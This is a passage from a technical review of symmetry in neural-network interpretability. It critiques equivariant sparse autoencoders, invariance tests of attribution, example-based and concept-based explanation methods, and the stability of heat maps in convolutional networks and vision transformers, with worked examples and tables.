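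$$h(\rho[g]x)\approx M_g\,h(x)\approx\sum_iz_i(x)\,M_g\,d_i.$$

Older methods impose similar structure. In *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (2020), the dictionary consists of the orbits of a few vectors under a group of matrices. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) gives each feature a dictionary vector with one block per symmetry. It trains the blocks to predict the activations for all the transformed images from the activations for the original. With 16 rotations and 16 reflections, a curve feature's blocks in an image classifier match only after a full turn, while a line feature's blocks also match after half a turn. The crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the group, a problem that equivariant sparse autoencoders avoid.

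An equivariant sparse autoencoder has two independently trained parts. The first is an autoencoder whose encoder has two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them and keeps only the strongest features. The encoder learns to give each feature the same strength for all transformed copies of an image, and the decoder reconstructs the activations for the image in a standard orientation. Erdogan and Lucic try three losses for this. The first trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the standard image's activations from every copy. The other two add a penalty to the usual reconstruction error, one if the strengths differ between copies and the other if the reconstructions differ. These losses encourage the strengths to be invariant but do not guarantee it. The second part is a matrix $M$ that learns to predict the effect of a quarter turn on the activations, so that $M^2$ predicts the effect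 of a half turn. Another matrix, $R$, handles reflections.

How well a matrix describes the change in activations has to be tested empirically. For quarter turns, Erdogan and Lucic report the share of variance that $M$ explains and the share explained by assuming no change. From these two shares, one can calculate how much $M$ reduces the error left by assuming no change.

| Network | Images | No change | Learned matrix | Error removed |
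|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network | Simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer | Simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ZooBot | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The assumption works almost perfectly for the small networks that Erdogan and Lucic trained on rotated shapes. For the large pretrained networks, much of the high explained variance comes from activations that hardly change, and the matrix fails to explain about half of the remaining variance. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the assumption's consequences. It proves that if a finite group acts linearly on the activations of an approximately equivariant encoder, the activations almost surely contain the regular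 representation. A quarter turn then cycles four directions in activation space, so the layer as a whole cannot be invariant.

Erdogan and Lucic test whether the features are useful by training classifiers, called probes, on them. Each test image has one of eight simple shapes in each quadrant, and the probes cover 180 yes-or-no questions about shape, position and orientation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1, for quarter turns with eight active features per image. It shows the better score from two dictionary sizes for ordinary autoencoders and the best score from the three losses for equivariant ones.

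| Question | Ordinary, 1 feature | Equivariant, 1 feature | Ordinary, 16 features | Equivariant, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.343 | 0.465 | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.094 | 0.465 | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| Shape and position | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.629 | 0.665 |
| Shape, position and orientation | 0.008 | 0.103 | 0.689 | 0.736 |

The advantage is largest when the probe can use only one feature. With reflections added and 16 features, the larger ordinary autoencoder scores 0.639 on shape and position, while the equivariant ones reach at most 0.599. This result contradicts Erdogan and Lucic's claim that the equivariant version wins on all tasks.

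The questions about orientation may also favour the equivariant version. Its probes use reconstructions transformed by a power of the matrix $M$, and choosing the right power requires knowing each image's rotation. Erdogan and Lucic do not describe a way to infer this rotation from the activations. If they supply it, the equivariant version's probes receive part of the answer, which the ordinary autoencoder's probes have to extract from the activations.

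The tests on 10,000 galaxy images and 41,906 blood cell images do not have this problem because the classes do not depend on orientation and the probes use only the feature strengths. Probes that use the equivariant autoencoders' features are again the most accurate, and on galaxies they match probes that use the network's full activations. On both datasets, the equivariant autoencoders generally reconstruct the activations less accurately than ordinary autoencoders, so choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error would have favoured the less useful features.

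## Test results on exactly invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested twelve explanation methods on networks built to be exactly invariant. The methods achieved a perfect score wherever a proof guarantees one. Two attribution methods that use random numbers scored lower, and it is unclear how much of their shortfall is real asymmetry rather than noise.

### The experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one classifier for each of five datasets. Two of these are the heartbeats and molecules described earlier. ModelNet40 contains computer models of 40 kinds of object, with each model converted into a cloud of 1,000 points. IMDb contains 50,000 film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing.

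| Data | Symmetry group | Network | Test inputs | Symmetries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | 187 cyclic shifts | Three convolutional layers, average over positions | 1,000 | All 187 |
| Mutagenicity molecules | Reorderings of the atoms | Five message-passing layers, sum over atoms | 433 | 50 sampled |
| ModelNet40 point clouds | Reorderings of 1,000 points | Deep Set, maximum over points | 1,000 | 50 sampled |
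| IMDb reviews | Reorderings of up to 128 words | Two-layer network on word counts | 500 | Unclear |
| FashionMNIST pictures | 100 translations | Three convolutional layers, average over positions | 500 | All 100 |

The last entry for the reviews is unclear because, as noted earlier, those scores cannot be exact.

Six of the twelve methods are attribution-based (Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT, Feature Ablation, Feature Permutation and Feature Occlusion). Four are example-based (influence functions, TracIn, SimplEx and representation similarity), and two are concept-based (concept activation vectors and concept activation regions). The methods that use internal activations ran on an invariant layer and, where possible, on an equivariant one.

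Crabbé and van der Schaar show the scores as box plots over the test inputs and give no table of averages, so readers can see which methods fell short of 1 but not by exactly how much.

| Method | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Feature Ablation (zero baseline) | Equivariant | About 1 |
| DeepLIFT (zero baseline) | Equivariant if all layers before pooling are | About 1 on molecules and point clouds |
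| Feature Occlusion (zero baseline) | Equivariant only if the windows wrap around | No failure reported |
| Gradient SHAP | At best equivariant in expectation | Below 1 |
| Feature Permutation | At best equivariant in expectation | Below 1 |
| Influence functions, TracIn | Invariant | About 1 |
| SimplEx, representation similarity, concept classifiers on an invariant layer | Invariant | About 1 |
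| The same on an equivariant layer | No guarantee | Mostly below 1 |

The lack of a reported failure for Feature Occlusion is unsurprising. If a window is three steps wide, moves one step at a time and does not wrap, only the two outermost steps at each end of a heartbeat belong to fewer windows than the rest. These four steps out of 187 are too few to lower the average much.

### Baselines and randomness

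Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from the low scores of Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation that an invariant baseline is crucial. The proofs support this conclusion better than the experiments do. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the ablation methods all ran with the zero baseline, which is invariant, and the only methods with other baselines also used randomness. A cleaner test would run Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline that is not invariant, such as one of the training recordings, so that any drop in its score would be due to the baseline alone.

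Gradient SHAP would give different results on every run even with a fixed baseline, because it picks random points on the path. The Captum version, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used, also adds Gaussian noise to the input each time, according to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page.

A small example shows how much damage the random points can do. The function

$$f(x)=\min(x_1,1)+\min(x_2,1)+\min(x_3,1)$$

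is invariant under every reordering. At the input (4, 1, 0) with the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1, 0). The first entry affects the output only during the first quarter of the path, after which it exceeds 1. If Gradient SHAP uses a single random point and no Gaussian noise, it therefore gives (4, 1, 0) with probability 1/4 and (0, 1, 0) with probability 3/4. These two results have a cosine similarity of only 0.24. The expected similarity of two runs on the same input is 0.72, and it rises to 0.85 with five random points and 0.98 with fifty. The expected similarity after a shift of the input is exactly the same, because the method treats all positions alike.

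Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the failures of Gradient SHAP with five FashionMNIST pictures. Translating each picture leaves the network's prediction practically unchanged, but the similarities between the translated picture's heat map and the original heat map translated the same way are 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21. They chose these examples from 50,000 pairs of picture and translation (500 test pictures and 100 translations) to show failure, so these values don't indicate the typical similarity.

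It is unclear how much of this is noise. If the baseline was zero, as the description of the experiments implies, all of it must be noise. If the baselines were random training pictures, asymmetry could also contribute, and Crabbé and van der Schaar report no repeated runs that would separate its effect from noise.

Feature Permutation cannot use a zero baseline because it always takes its baselines from the batch, according to Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix*. Its low scores on the point clouds are probably noise too, since randomly ordered points give an invariant distribution of baselines. Noise may also explain its scores on heartbeats and pictures, depending on whether the software transformed the whole batch together or only the input it was explaining.

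### Example-based explanations

Influence functions and TracIn were invariant on every dataset, but this was an easy test because the experiments used gradients for only the last layer's weights, with 100 training examples. The proof also covers gradients for all the weights, which the experiments did not test.

SimplEx and representation similarity have no invariance guarantee on an equivariant layer. On the point clouds, SimplEx scored below 1 with such a layer, as expected. Representation similarity is not listed among the methods that fell short on this dataset, so it apparently scored close to 1.

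This is odd, because the two methods use the same information about the input. Expanding the quantity that SimplEx minimizes gives

$$\Big\lVert h(x)-\sum_nw_nh(x^n)\Big\rVert^2=\lVert h(x)\rVert^2-2\sum_nw_n\,h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n)+\Big\lVert\sum_nw_nh(x^n)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the weights $w_n$, and the last does not depend on the input. SimplEx therefore depends on the input only through the inner products $h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n)$, which are the representation similarity scores.

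The cosine similarity may explain this. Suppose an equivariant layer's two activations are (8, 7) for the input and the first training example, and (7, 8) for the second training example. A symmetry that swaps the two positions changes the input's activations to (7, 8).

| Method | Before the swap | After the swap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | (113, 112) | (112, 113) | 0.99996 |
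| SimplEx | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Both methods now rank the second example first, but only SimplEx gets a low score. If all the activations have a large component in common, the representation similarity scores are all large and nearly equal, so the cosine similarity between two inputs' score vectors is close to 1 even when the inputs are unrelated. Subtracting the average score before comparing, or using a rank correlation, is a better test of whether the ranking of training examples is stable.

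### Concept-based explanations

The concept classifiers were invariant on invariant layers but not on equivariant ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that the classifiers on equivariant layers fail to generalize because they do not respect a symmetry that the layer respects.

The sizes of the layers make this failure likely. For the heartbeats, the equivariant layer has 23,936 activations, while the invariant layer has only 32. The classifiers learned from 200 recordings, so a linear classifier on the equivariant layer has far more weights than examples and can easily associate a concept with the time steps at which it happened to occur. For the kernel-based classifiers, Crabbé and van der Schaar first reduced the activations to ten principal components, but these components can still depend on position.

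*Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations* (2024), a doctoral thesis, shows that SimplEx and concept activation regions give the same explanations after an orthogonal transformation of the activation space, such as a reordering of positions. This does not guarantee invariant explanations at equivariant layers, because the result requires the training activations to be transformed along with those of the input. When a heartbeat shifts, only its own activations move, and the activations that the classifier learned from stay the same.

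The concepts were simple ones, "top" and "shoe" for FashionMNIST and others including "container" and "elongated" for the point clouds. Crabbé and van der Schaar inferred these from the class labels, so a classifier for them mostly has to recover the class, which the network's later layers already separate. The concepts for molecules were chemical groups known to be toxic, and a program searched each molecule for them. There were no concepts for the film reviews.

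### Limits of the experiments

The networks are small, with layer sizes that imply about 10,000 weights for the molecules, 33,000 for the heartbeats, 89,000 for the pictures and 209,000 for the point clouds. The proofs hold for exactly invariant networks of any size. Size may matter a great deal for the methods without a guarantee, though, because the noise in Gradient SHAP depends on how much the gradient varies along the path, and a concept classifier's behaviour depends on the layer it uses.

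Molecules have different numbers of atoms, so their equivariant activations differ in size and cannot be compared entry by entry. This ruled out SimplEx, representation similarity and both kinds of concept classifier on the equivariant layers of the graph network. The evidence about equivariant layers therefore comes only from convolutional networks and a Deep Set. Feature Permutation could not run on the molecules either, because it needs inputs of equal size, and Feature Occlusion could not run on the molecules or point clouds because it needs a grid.

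### Newer tests on graph networks

No one seems to have independently replicated the whole set of experiments yet, but two papers from 2026 partly overlap with them. Xu and colleagues applied their automorphism test to seven explanation methods on three-layer graph networks. Their data include 25 molecules that each have two interchangeable nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms). Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same total score, a ratio of 1.00, as expected from the proofs.

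They also checked how exactly the invariance holds in computer arithmetic. In their largest series, of 884 comparisons, the network's outputs for equivalent explanations differed in only four, each time by $2^{-16}$, or about 0.000015. A shortfall visible in a box plot is therefore too large to be a rounding error.

The automorphism test is weaker than the equivariance score in one respect. It checks that equivalent parts of one graph get equal scores, but not that the scores follow the nodes when the nodes are renumbered. On a graph with no nontrivial automorphisms, any scores pass the test.

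Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, supply the kind of control that is missing for Gradient SHAP. They compare repeated explanations of the same input in pairs. If $a$ and $b$ are two edge attributions rescaled to length 1, their stability is

$$1-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{2}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1-s(a,b)}{2}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. They tested eight methods on ten tasks and found generally high stability. To use this as a control for an equivariance score, one has to convert it first. A stability of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98, and two perpendicular attributions still have a stability of 0.29.

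### Choosing a baseline, a method and a layer

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend an invariant baseline for attributions. For pictures under translations, any single-colour baseline is invariant, which leaves the choice of colour open. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies on dark areas. Someone who wants to know whether a picture's dark background matters should therefore also try a grey or white baseline.

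A deterministic method is preferable if there is enough compute to run it. With the zero baseline, Gradient SHAP only approximates Integrated Gradients, so it is better to compute Integrated Gradients directly. If Gradient SHAP is necessary, one should increase the number of random points until repeated runs on the same input agree. Feature Ablation with the zero baseline can often replace Feature Permutation, although it measures a slightly different effect, since it removes a feature instead of exchanging its value for a typical one.

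The recommended methods for example-based explanations are influence functions, TracIn, and SimplEx or representation similarity applied to an invariant layer. Influence functions and TracIn use the loss, so they need a label for the input, which is often unknown in practice. SimplEx and representation similarity don't need a label, and on an invariant layer they are just as invariant.

Concept classifiers should also use an invariant layer, unless the concept depends on position or orientation. In the networks tested here, the first layer after pooling is the natural choice. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that concept activation vectors on the equivariant layer of the point-cloud network scored below 1, and that moving them to the invariant layer raised the score to about 1.

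## Explanations of approximately invariant networks

Most image classifiers in practical use are only approximately invariant, so the proofs for exactly invariant networks don't cover them. Even if a classifier's output barely changes under a symmetry, a gradient explanation can be very wrong, because two functions can have almost the same values and very different slopes.

### Equal outputs with different gradients

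Take the function

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_1).$$

Swapping the two entries changes the output by at most 0.002. At some inputs it changes nothing at all:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient that equivariance requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, π/1000) | π/1000 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (π/1000, 0) | π/1000 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

The cosine similarity in the second row is 0.894, and a higher-frequency sine term makes it much lower. If the last term is $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$, swapping the inputs still changes the output by at most 0.002. But the gradients at (0, π/10,000) and the swapped point (π/10,000, 0) are (11, 1) and (−9, 1), and their cosine similarity after alignment is 0.02.

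To see what goes wrong in general, let $d(x)=f(\rho x)-f(x)$ be the change in output under a symmetry $\rho$. For an orthogonal representation, differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla f(\rho x)=\rho\,\nabla f(x)+\rho\,\nabla d(x).$$

The error is the gradient of $d$, which can be large even if $d$ is tiny. If $d$ is smooth, its size never exceeds $\epsilon$, and its second derivative in any direction never exceeds $M$ in size, then by a classical inequality its slope is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon M}$. For the function in the table, this bound is 2 and the actual maximum slope is 1.41. But $M$ can be very large, and no finite $M$ exists for networks made of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers by zero), because they have kinks.

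### Integrated Gradients and ablation

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path, which can smooth out rapid oscillations. In the first example, with the zero baseline, it gives the scores $x_1+0.001\sin(1000\,x_1)$ and $x_2$. The oscillation changes the first score by at most 0.001, which is negligible unless the score itself is that small.

This works because the wave depends on only one entry. For a permutation representation and an invariant baseline, the error of Integrated Gradients is $\rho$ applied to the attribution of $d$. By completeness, the entries of that attribution add up to $d(x)$, so the errors nearly cancel in total. Individual errors can still be large. Consider

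$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+0.001\,\sin\!\big(1000\,(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

A swap again changes the output by at most 0.002. The two entries are equal everywhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient there is (2, 0) and Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0). Swapping the entries of (1, 1) leaves it unchanged, so an equivariant method would give both entries the same score. The similarity after alignment is 0.

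Ablation gives almost perfect scores of (1.0008, 0.9992) at the same input. An ablation score is the difference between two outputs and uses no slope, so a symmetry that changes no output by more than $\epsilon$ changes no ablation score by more than $2\epsilon$. The same bound holds for exact Shapley values with one invariant baseline, since they average such differences.

However, the limit requires near-invariance on the ablated inputs too, and a network may be nearly invariant only on realistic data. Suppose a network discards every second position and adds up the rest, so that $f(x)=x_1+x_3$. Neighbouring values in the signal (5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9) are close, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually are, and shifting the signal by one place doesn't change the output.

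| | Original signal | Shifted signal | Required for the shifted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients and ablation, zero baseline | (5, 0, 5, 0) | (4.9, 0, 5.1, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 5) |

All three methods have a similarity of 0 here. Setting the first entry of the original signal to zero gives an output of 5, but shifting the resulting signal changes the output to 10. Zeroing one entry makes the signal rough, and this network is far from invariant on rough signals. Layers that discard positions are common in image classifiers, so this example is more realistic than the ones with fast waves.

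### Steerable image classifiers

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested two kinds of approximately invariant networks. The first kind is the steerable image classifiers, trained on CIFAR100 (small colour photographs in 100 categories) and STL10 (larger ones in ten). These classifiers enforce fewer symmetries in later layers, going from eight rotations with reflections to four rotations with reflections, and then to reflection only, so training can break the rotation symmetry.

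They found that during training the output stayed almost invariant, while its gradient lost its equivariance. They also show five STL10 pictures whose DeepLIFT heat maps have similarities between 0.66 and 0.72 after alignment, although the predictions are practically the same. As with the clothing pictures, they selected these to illustrate failure.

To test whether the scores depend on the test data, they applied the STL10 network to CINIC-10, which has nearly the same categories and includes pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The scores were consistent with those on STL10.

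| Method | Type of score | Mean on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Equivariance | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | Equivariance | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | Equivariance | 0.81 |
| Influence functions | Invariance | 0.99 |
| TracIn | Invariance | 0.99 |
| SimplEx, "invariant" layer | Invariance | 0.87 |
| SimplEx, equivariant layer | Invariance | 0.83 |
| Representation similarity, "invariant" layer | Invariance | 0.98 |
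| Representation similarity, equivariant layer | Invariance | 0.64 |

The scores average over eight symmetries, including the identity. Excluding it lowers the Integrated Gradients score from 0.87 to 0.85. That is clearly below the perfect score on exactly invariant networks, but unrelated attributions with mixed signs would score close to 0, so the attributions still largely agree. This fits the analysis above, in which averaging over a path removes some but not all of the gradient's error.

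Influence functions and TracIn do well because they use a shortcut, taking gradients for only the last layer's weights. These gradients depend only on the final activations and the prediction errors, which change little if the output changes little. Gradients for all the weights might be less stable.

The SimplEx scores may be less impressive than they look, because SimplEx's mixture weights can't be negative and two unrelated explanations can therefore have a high similarity if the weight is spread over many training examples. Representation similarity uses inner products, which can have either sign on the equivariant layer (the first convolution). This may be why its score there is so much lower.

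Perturbation-based methods are missing from these tests because they need at least one network evaluation per feature. An STL10 image has 27,648 features, so scoring ablation on 500 images and eight symmetries would take about 111 million evaluations. The tests therefore don't show whether ablation would have kept a higher score than the gradient-based methods.

### Networks that flatten their activations

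The second kind consists of the heartbeat and clothing classifiers with a flattening step in place of the global average. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained each twice, once with random shifts of the training data and once without. The version trained on shifted data was almost invariant, but its feature attributions were still far from equivariant. They conclude that one should not assume a network's invariance is linearly related to that of its explanations, and that a method's perfect score on an invariant network guarantees nothing about its score on an approximately invariant one.

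Besides the flattening, the variants differ from the original heartbeat network in having a pooling layer after each convolution. This layer keeps only the larger of every two neighbouring activations, which also breaks the shift symmetry. The experiment therefore can't show which change caused the damage.

The measure of the networks' own invariance is also lenient. It is the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities before and after the shift. If a shift changes the probabilities of a normal and an abnormal heartbeat from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the diagnosis flips, but the similarity is still 0.92.

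Confident predictions make this worse. A two-class network typically computes a number $z$, the log-odds, and converts it to a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a shift lowers $z$ from 7 to 5, $p$ changes only from 0.9991 to 0.9933. The gradients satisfy

$$\nabla p=p\,(1-p)\,\nabla z,$$

and cosine similarity ignores the factor $p(1-p)$. The conversion therefore hides asymmetry in the output but not in the gradient. Some of the apparent gap between outputs and explanations may come from this, and comparing the log-odds as well would show how much.

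### Common changes to photographs

*Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen, 2023) studies image changes that occur when people take pictures. Changes in brightness, hue and saturation should leave a heat map unchanged, while rotation, scaling and translation should transform it in the same way as the picture. The changes don't all form groups, and the networks have no built-in symmetry under most of them.

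They drew 500 random pictures from ImageNet and kept those the network classified correctly, which left 391 for their main network, a ResNet50. They applied each kind of change in equal steps, over a range wide enough that the probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% on average at one end. At each step they calculated the correlation between the heat map of the changed picture and the heat map it should have, using only the area visible in both pictures.

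The area under the resulting curve measures how stable the explanation is. Dividing it by the corresponding area for the predicted probability gives a ratio that is below 1 when the explanation is less stable than the prediction.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
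| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

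Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs. The three versions use different rules to divide it. The standard errors are at most 0.007, so the differences between methods are not sampling noise. Tětková and Hansen found similar tendencies in two other convolutional networks.

The gradient does roughly twice as well under translation as under rotation or scaling. The measurement could explain part of this difference, because rotating or scaling a heat map involves interpolation, which blurs the fine, noisy pattern of a gradient map. The smoother EpsilonPlusFlat maps show no such advantage for translation.

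Input×Gradient does clearly worse than the plain gradient only for brightness changes. It multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so adding a constant to every pixel changes the scores even where the gradient stays the same.

Guided Backpropagation was the most stable method in most columns, but it did poorly in a second test, in which Tětková and Hansen blackened the most important pixels and measured how far the probability fell. They cite earlier work showing that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution partly reconstruct the picture and depend little on the network. A reconstruction moves with the picture. The LRP versions did well on both tests.

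Tětková and Hansen compared the ResNet50 with one trained on a smaller set of random changes to the pictures. The two networks' explanations were about equally stable under changes in brightness, so the more varied training did not help. Both networks were trained with random cropping and resizing, so the comparison can't show how stable explanations would be without training on shifted and rescaled pictures.

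### Patches and positions in transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes this step as a convolution whose stride equals the patch size, so it is an extreme case of discarding positions. A 224×224-pixel picture with 16×16-pixel patches gives 14×14 tokens. Shifting the picture by 16 pixels moves each patch exactly to where a neighboring patch was, but shifting it by one pixel changes the content of every patch. Only one in 256 cyclic shifts is a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions.

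Position encodings break the shift symmetry of vision transformers. The network adds a learned vector to each token based on its position, and these vectors stay in place when the image shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies patches and position encodings as the parts that are not shift-equivariant, while the layers that process each token separately are.

Some transformers add further obstacles. Swin, a widely used design, computes attention within windows of 7×7 tokens and merges blocks of 2×2 tokens between stages. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) points out that a shift changes which tokens share a window unless it is a multiple of the window size. Merging halves the resolution, so a one-token shift should become a half-token shift, which the grid can't represent.

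Training can compensate for much of a network's lack of built-in equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined hundreds of trained image networks and found that transformers can end up more equivariant than convolutional networks. The Lie derivative measures how fast the output changes as a transformation begins. For a classifier, this is the slope of the output in the direction that the transformation moves the input. The gradient also contains the slopes in all other directions, so a small Lie derivative does not guarantee an equivariant heat map.

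### Relevance propagation in vision transformers

*HiLRP* extends relevance propagation to transformers such as Swin. It starts with the network's raw score for a class and has a rule for each of four types of operation:

- A linear layer divides the score $R_i$ of each output among its inputs $a_j$ in proportion to $a_j\,(w_{ij}+\gamma\,w_{ij}^+)$, where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The default is $\gamma=0.25$.
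- For products of two activations, as in attention, the method treats one factor as fixed and passes the score through the other.
- For normalization, it treats the divisor as fixed.
- Where an operation only rearranges activations, the scores move with them.

The theorem on equivariance concerns a rearrangement $\pi$ of the pixels, such as a cyclic shift. Let $F_\ell(x)$ be the tokens at depth $\ell$, and $\Pi_\ell$ the rearrangement of tokens that corresponds to $\pi$. If

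$$F_\ell(\pi x)=\Pi_\ell F_\ell(x)\ \text{ at every depth, and }\ f(\pi x)=f(x),$$

then the pixel scores satisfy $R(\pi x)=\pi R(x)$. The idea is that if the tokens are merely rearranged, each token's share of the score moves with it.

As written, the premise is slightly too weak because it restricts the activations but not the weights. Suppose the first layer copies each of two inputs into two channels, giving the tokens $(x_1,x_1)$ and $(x_2,x_2)$. The output is the first token's first channel, plus twice the second token's first channel, minus the second token's second channel. This equals $x_1+x_2$, and the premise holds for swapping the inputs. Yet at (1, 1) the rule for linear layers gives the inputs scores of 0.91 and 1.09 instead of equal scores. The theorem also requires each layer to treat all tokens alike, which transformer layers with shared weights generally do, apart from position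 encodings.

HiLRP's equivariance held to machine precision on an idealized cyclic model that satisfies the theorem's premise exactly. This confirms that the implementation follows the theorem, but it doesn't show that deployed networks satisfy the premise. *HiLRP* states that ordinary vision transformers do if the shift is a multiple of the patch size. That can't be right for transformers with absolute position encodings, since the encodings don't move with the image.

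The premise also fails for Swin, as *HiLRP* acknowledges, because the window size is odd and each merging halves the token grid along both axes. With the usual patches of 4×4 pixels, a shift by one window is 28 pixels, or seven tokens, which becomes 3.5 tokens after the first merging. A shift by two windows fails at the second merging, and a shift by four fails at the third. A shift by eight windows returns the image to its original position.

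The experiment on Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer, therefore measures approximate equivariance. When the picture was shifted by whole windows, the forward pass drifted by 0.07. The rank correlation between the HiLRP map of the shifted picture and the original picture's map, shifted by the same amount, was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. HiLRP's correlation declined as the drift grew.

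*HiLRP* concludes that the attribution follows the network and not just the picture. The decline with growing drift supports this, but the advantage over the gradient does not. The gradient follows the network exactly, by definition, and a low correlation can correctly describe how the network's slopes change. Maps that favour positive contributions may also be smoother, and smooth maps with a central object tend to correlate even for different pictures. Comparing maps of unrelated pictures would show how much of the 0.90 correlation is due to this.

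A separate test of accuracy on the same network provides better evidence. By this measure, HiLRP was more accurate as well as more stable, at least on Swin-T. Its rank correlation with estimated Shapley values for image segments was 0.53, compared with 0.21 for the gradient and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients. The test used only 50 images, but the uncertainty is about 0.06, well below these differences.

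### How far learned invariance extends

A network that learns a symmetry from transformed examples may be invariant only under transformations like those it has seen. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small transformer that classifies point clouds and has no position encodings. They trained it on a limited number of transformed copies of each cloud and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed under further transformations.

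On a synthetic dataset with five classes, a few copies were enough for translations, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, needed many more copies and still gave lower accuracy and larger changes in the output. On ModelNet10, a smaller version of ModelNet40, combinations such as rotation with translation were harder to learn than either one alone.

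Santos-Escriche and colleagues then trained the transformer on small transformations and tested it on larger ones. It remained approximately invariant, most easily under scaling and least easily under translation. A Deep Set trained in the same way did little better than guessing under large translations. Learned invariance can therefore extend well beyond the training range, depending on the architecture and the symmetry.

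These measurements cover only outputs, so the gradients could still differ. An evaluation of explanations should measure the network's invariance over exactly the transformations used for the equivariance score, because a classifier that tolerates 10° rotations may respond quite differently to a 90° rotation.

### The score a faithful explanation should get

Suppose a network computes $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, which describes the network exactly. An equivariant explanation would change to (1, 3) when the inputs are swapped, but the gradient stays at (3, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. A method that always returned (2, 2) would have a perfect equivariance score but describe the network incorrectly.

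Crabbé and van der Schaar accept that explanations of an approximately invariant network should not be exactly equivariant, but they expect a faithful explanation to keep a high score. That expectation is reasonable for methods that use only outputs, if the network is nearly invariant on every input they evaluate. It is wrong for gradients, as the fast waves show. Dividing by the stability of the prediction, as Tětková and Hansen do, doesn't solve the problem. If a network has uneven slopes, expecting a ratio of 1 for its gradient is no more appropriate than expecting a high score.

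A better reference uses a second network, $f\circ\rho$, which first applies the symmetry to its input and then computes $f$. Write $e(f,x)$ for the explanation of network $f$ at input $x$. A method that has no preference of its own among positions satisfies

$$e(f,\rho x)=\rho\,e(f\circ\rho,\,x)$$

for every network, invariant or not. This is the functional anonymity axiom from earlier, applied to a symmetry. In the example, $f\circ\rho$ computes $x_1+3x_2$ and has the gradient (1, 3). Swapping the entries gives (3, 1), the correct gradient of $f$ at the swapped input.

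For an invariant network, $f\circ\rho=f$, and the equation reduces to ordinary equivariance. For other networks, it helps separate the network's contribution to a low equivariance score from the explanation method's. Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline satisfies the equation under any permutation representation, so any shortfall in its score comes entirely from the network. With a non-invariant baseline or fixed occlusion windows, the equation can fail, and the similarity between its two sides shows how much the method contributes. The check requires one additional explanation per symmetry, and random methods again need repeated runs as a control.

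The right remedy depends on the cause. If the network is responsible, averaging heat maps over small transformations, as *DAVE* (2026) does for vision transformers, hides a real asymmetry. Jiao and colleagues instead train the network itself to rely on matching evidence.

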